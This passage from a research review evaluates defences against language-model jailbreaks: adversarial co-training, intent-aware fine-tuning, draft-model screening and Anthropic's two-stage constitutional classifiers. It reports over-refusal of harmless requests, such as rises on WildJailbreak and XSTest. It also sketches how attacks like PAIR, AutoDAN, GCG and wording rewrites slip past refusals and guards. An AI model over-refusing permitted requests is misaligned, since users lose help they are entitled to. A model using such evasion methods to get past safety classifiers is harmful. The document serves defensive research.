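| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 11.2% | 6.4% |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO cut the attack success rate on HarmBench by three-quarters, from 18.8% to 4.7%. The rate on DAN fell by only 39%, and more than a fifth of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked. The researchers suspect that the attacker's lack of variety is the cause, because a defender trained against one strategy may be poorly prepared for others.

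Co-training with the larger attacker made the defender safer than co-training with the smaller one, but it also made the defender refuse more harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8% before co-training to 4.4% with the smaller attacker and 11.2% with the larger. On XSTest, the defender refused only five more of the 250 safe questions than before co-training, and in three repeat runs of 300 steps, the average number of refusals did not rise.

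Which method seems over-cautious depends on the test. AdvGame refused almost three times as many harmless XSTest questions as AdvGRPO did with the larger attacker, but only half as many harmless WildJailbreak requests. A developer who ran just one of these tests could easily pick the wrong defender. General knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed under AdvGRPO, so a developer could not have detected the extra refusals from those scores either.

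All the attacks in the table come from fixed collections. The researchers did not report training a new attacker against the finished defender, which would have been the hardest test.

Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks. They ranked one group of attacks by success rate, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in that test and in tests on kinds of task left out of training. GPT-Red then attacked the finished model in scenarios based on a public competition and succeeded less than 4% of the time. On one difficult class of attack, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attempts, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

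These figures all concern prompt injection, so they provide little evidence about whether GPT-5.6 refuses a harmful request that its own user has reworded. Even for prompt injection, resistance to an existing attacker can be temporary. In *Climbing the Hill*, an attacker became several times as successful against GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same family, after training against it.

### Stating the intent before answering

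If a rewrite works by avoiding words that the model has learned to refuse, the model might resist it better by first working out what the user wants. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, fine-tuned models to do this. They used 100 disguised harmful requests, each paired with its plain version. A larger model was given both versions, explained the intent behind the disguised one, and wrote a safe reply. The fine-tuned models learned to produce the explanation and the reply from the disguised request alone.

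The training set also contained about five times as many harmless requests, with their intentions and ordinary answers. The explanations never label a request as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could directly cause a wrong refusal. For the question about killing a child process, the model might first write that the user wants to stop a program started by another program, which leaves little reason to refuse.

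Yeo and colleagues used PAIR to attack the defended models on 100 harmful requests. PAIR adapts to each refusal, so this is a harder test than replaying old attacks. The table gives PAIR's success rates. "Prompted" means that the model was instructed to analyse the intent but not trained to do so.

| Target | No added defence | Ordinary refusal training | Intent, prompted | Intent, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
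| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 98% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 100% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 96% | 60% | 40% |

Ordinary refusal training on plainly worded harmful requests gave almost no protection. A model can learn to refuse plain requests and still comply with disguised ones, which is another reason for caution about R2J's retrained model.

Training on intent helped a great deal, but the success rates somewhat overstate its effect. An attack counted as a success only if the judge scored the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. On GPT-4.1 mini, 40% of answers got a 10 and the average score over all requests was 6.5, so the rest must have averaged (6.5 − 0.40 × 10) / 0.60 = 4.2. Many of those answers were probably more than plain refusals.

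Only the intent-trained models saw disguised requests in training, so some of their gain over ordinary refusal training may come from those examples rather than from stating the intent. But Yeo and colleagues also took attacks that had fully succeeded on models without intent training and retried them with the written intentions added as context. This stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and many of those on Llama, though it did little for Qwen. The stated intent itself therefore seems to help a model that already has reasonable safety training.

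Intent training also reduced over-refusal on XSTest for Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, while ordinary refusal training increased it substantially. For example, the intent-trained model correctly interpreted a question about how to "smash" an exam as a request for help doing well. But intent training lowered Llama's score on a set of science questions by 4.8 points, and it requires the model to write an explanation before every answer.

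PAIR's invented scenarios may be easier to see through than a short rewrite that only softens the wording. This study included no attacker trained against the intent-trained models. The strongest attack tested, which made up to 200 attempts per request, still succeeded 49% of the time on Qwen.

### Letting small models answer first

A rewrite can hide the purpose of a request, but a useful answer has to contain what the user wanted. A guard, a separate model that looks for harmful content, therefore has more evidence when it reads the answer than when it reads the prompt. Llama Guard 2, reading only the prompts, caught 71.6% of AutoDAN's attacks on a large Llama 3 model. If the guard waits for the answer, the operator pays for a full response from a large model even when the guard blocks it.

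*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, published in May 2026, uses jailbreak transfer to get similar evidence with less compute. A tiny model with 125 or 135 million parameters writes 20 draft answers to the prompt. Llama Guard 2 checks each draft together with the prompt, and the system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts are flagged as unsafe. The user never sees the drafts, so their quality doesn't matter. The guard can therefore catch an attack on the large model even if it works on the small one only some of the time.

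This defence reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with the same guard reading only prompts. It let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the guard alone. Checking a prompt took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the large model's full answer sometimes took minutes.

The reduction varied widely between attacks, at 57% for GCG's nonsense suffixes and only 7.7% for AutoDAN, whose prompts are closer to normal language. AutoDAN's prompts also transferred less often to the small models, with most rates below 20%.

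The system blocks a prompt if at least four of 20 drafts are unsafe. If the drafts were independent and each had a 30% chance of being unsafe, it would block 89% of attacks. At 10%, it would block only 13%. Fluent rewrites could produce unsafe drafts at the lower rate, since very small models often have different weaknesses from large ones and may not understand a subtle request well enough to answer it. The published averages don't include a rewriting attack, so how well the method works against one is unknown.

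### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Large developers have the resources to check the model's actual answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic developed to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer alone. The new version checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes, and can stop it partway through. The prompt matters because an answer such as "twice as much, but more slowly" is meaningless without it.

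Running a good classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the system works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the target model's internal activations. This adds very little compute because the model produces those activations anyway. If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier to make the decision. The first stage can have many false alarms because they only send exchanges to the second stage.

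On Anthropic's production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. It used about a fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that reads every exchange. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so the share of harmless ones blocked could be lower. But most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so the rate could be much higher for related science. If 1% of exchanges concerned such science and all the flags fell on those, the system would block 5% of them, enough for a chemist or biologist to notice.

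Cunningham and colleagues tested these systems by offering rewards for a single strategy that worked on eight forbidden questions. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
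| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two stages, without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Testers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. At the older system's rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be luck. The two newer designs together had seven vulnerabilities, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate, which is better evidence of an improvement. The final system, which uses probes, did best. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a strategy that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the reward programme had found one against the version without probes, using automated tools and substantial effort.

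This is the strongest published result for a defence that doesn't depend on the wording of the request, but it doesn't measure how well the system stops rewriting. A rewriter looks for a separate wording for each request, whereas these tests counted only strategies that worked on most of the questions. The testers were human, and no one reported running a trained attacker such as R2J's against the system.

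A classifier that reads the model's answer should still help against a rewriter, because rewording a request does not change what a useful answer has to contain. If the rewrite asks a milder question, the answer is milder too, and the classifier can rightly let it through. The classifiers Yeo and colleagues tried gave only limited protection and also blocked harmless requests, so this defence depends heavily on how well a developer trains the classifier.

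Anthropic's system also covers a narrow subject, where experts can describe in advance what a dangerous answer would contain. Most requests in AdvBench and HarmBench concern other harms, such as fraud and malware. In those areas, the same text can have both honest and criminal uses, like the code repairs in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.
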